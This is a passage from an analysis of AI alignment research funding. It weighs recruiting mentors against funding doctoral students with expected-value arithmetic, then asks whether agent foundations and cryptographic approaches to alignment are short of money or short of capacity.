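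Nobody knows T, so suppose there is a 40% chance that three years remain and a 60% chance that ten do. With a return of 1.5 times the bar, recruiting loses the equivalent of $0.45 million in the short case and gains $6.9 million in the long one, for an expected gain of about $4 million. Funding doctorates loses $3.75 million in the short case and gains $1.5 million in the long one, for an expected loss of $0.6 million. A funder can therefore think time is probably too short for students and still have good reason to recruit.

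How much other directions lose depends on where the recruits come from. If the three mentors leave alignment groups where their work returned 1.3 times the bar, the yearly gain falls from $1.05 million to $0.42 million, and recruiting takes 5.6 years to break even instead of 3.4. If their old work was as valuable as the new, recruiting never breaks even. Recruiting from mathematics departments takes hardly anything away from other alignment directions.

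The result is most sensitive to r, which is also what funders disagree about most. Lowering the return from 1.5 to 1.1 adds nearly six years to the break-even time for recruiting. Two funders who agree on the forecast of AI progress and on how fast a direction can grow could still reach opposite decisions.

### Agent foundations

The signs for agent foundations are mixed. Pay does not suggest that there is too much money for too few mentors. If funders had been competing for people like Demski, someone would probably have made him an offer when he was out of work in 2024.

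Funders seem to refuse grants mainly because they doubt the work. Todd cites most agent foundations research as an example of work that Open Philanthropy judged to be below its bar, and adds that the funder might be wrong about some of it. He separately lists groups from the rationality community, including MIRI, that Good Ventures had stopped funding. MIRI was for years the main employer in agent foundations, so the direction may also have lost support for reasons unrelated to its research.

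Other funders have only partly filled the gap. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* urges one funder to add agent foundations as a focus area. A few donors look for such work, including the individual who wrote *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*. An applicant can therefore seek funding elsewhere, but the decision may depend on one or two people's opinions.

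Hiring plans provide evidence of both capacity limits and misallocation. MacDermott's $500,000 plan is specific enough for a funder to test. But the researchers who left MIRI in 2024 had not agreed on leaders or an agenda, so a large joint grant would have been premature.

During the 2021 funding surplus, MIRI was scaling back its research while donors were looking for ways to spend more, which suggests that a lack of money is not the whole problem.

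This suggests that agent foundations could use somewhat more money than it gets, perhaps a few million dollars a year for experienced people without secure salaries and for tests of plans like MacDermott's. Whether funders are wrong to withhold that money depends on r. An offer of $50 million a year would soon run into a capacity limit, because few people can choose good problems or judge the results. Nobody seems to have made a public five-year offer to established researchers in logic, probability and decision theory, which would be an informative experiment.

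### Cryptographic approaches

Cryptographic and complexity-theoretic approaches to alignment also have few full-time researchers, but thousands of people are trained in the underlying fields. Professors in these fields already supervise students, and reviewers at established conferences can check proofs. A grant can pay for a student or for a professor's relief from teaching, and funders don't have to train a mentor first.

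These researchers still need someone to explain which results would matter for alignment, but that takes less time than supervision. Suppose an alignment researcher spends 30 hours every six months advising a cryptography group, compared with 112 hours supervising a junior. In 336 hours, they could advise eleven groups or supervise three juniors. At $500,000 a year per group, the eleven groups could use $5.5 million, while a mentor with three juniors uses $700,000.

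The Alignment Project made a real offer of funding, and the response was encouraging because several cryptographers won grants. The unfunded proposals may have included many more good ones from cryptographers, or none. When the planned second round became unlikely, some of these researchers lost a possible source of money for reasons unrelated to whether they could use it.

Open calls have mostly missed a gap in verification. If nobody in AI safety offered Aumann and Lindell money to extend their cryptographic framework, the work was limited by how funders allocated money, not by the field's capacity to use it.

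So the case for misallocation is stronger here than in agent foundations, at least for the next few million dollars. It would weaken if funders made long, well-paid offers to fifty cryptographers and received only lightly reworded versions of proposals the cryptographers were already sending to other agencies. The NIH grant winners Myers studied drifted back to their old subjects within about five years, so a funder who wants cryptographers to become alignment mentors would have to pay them for longer than that or find problems they want to keep working on.
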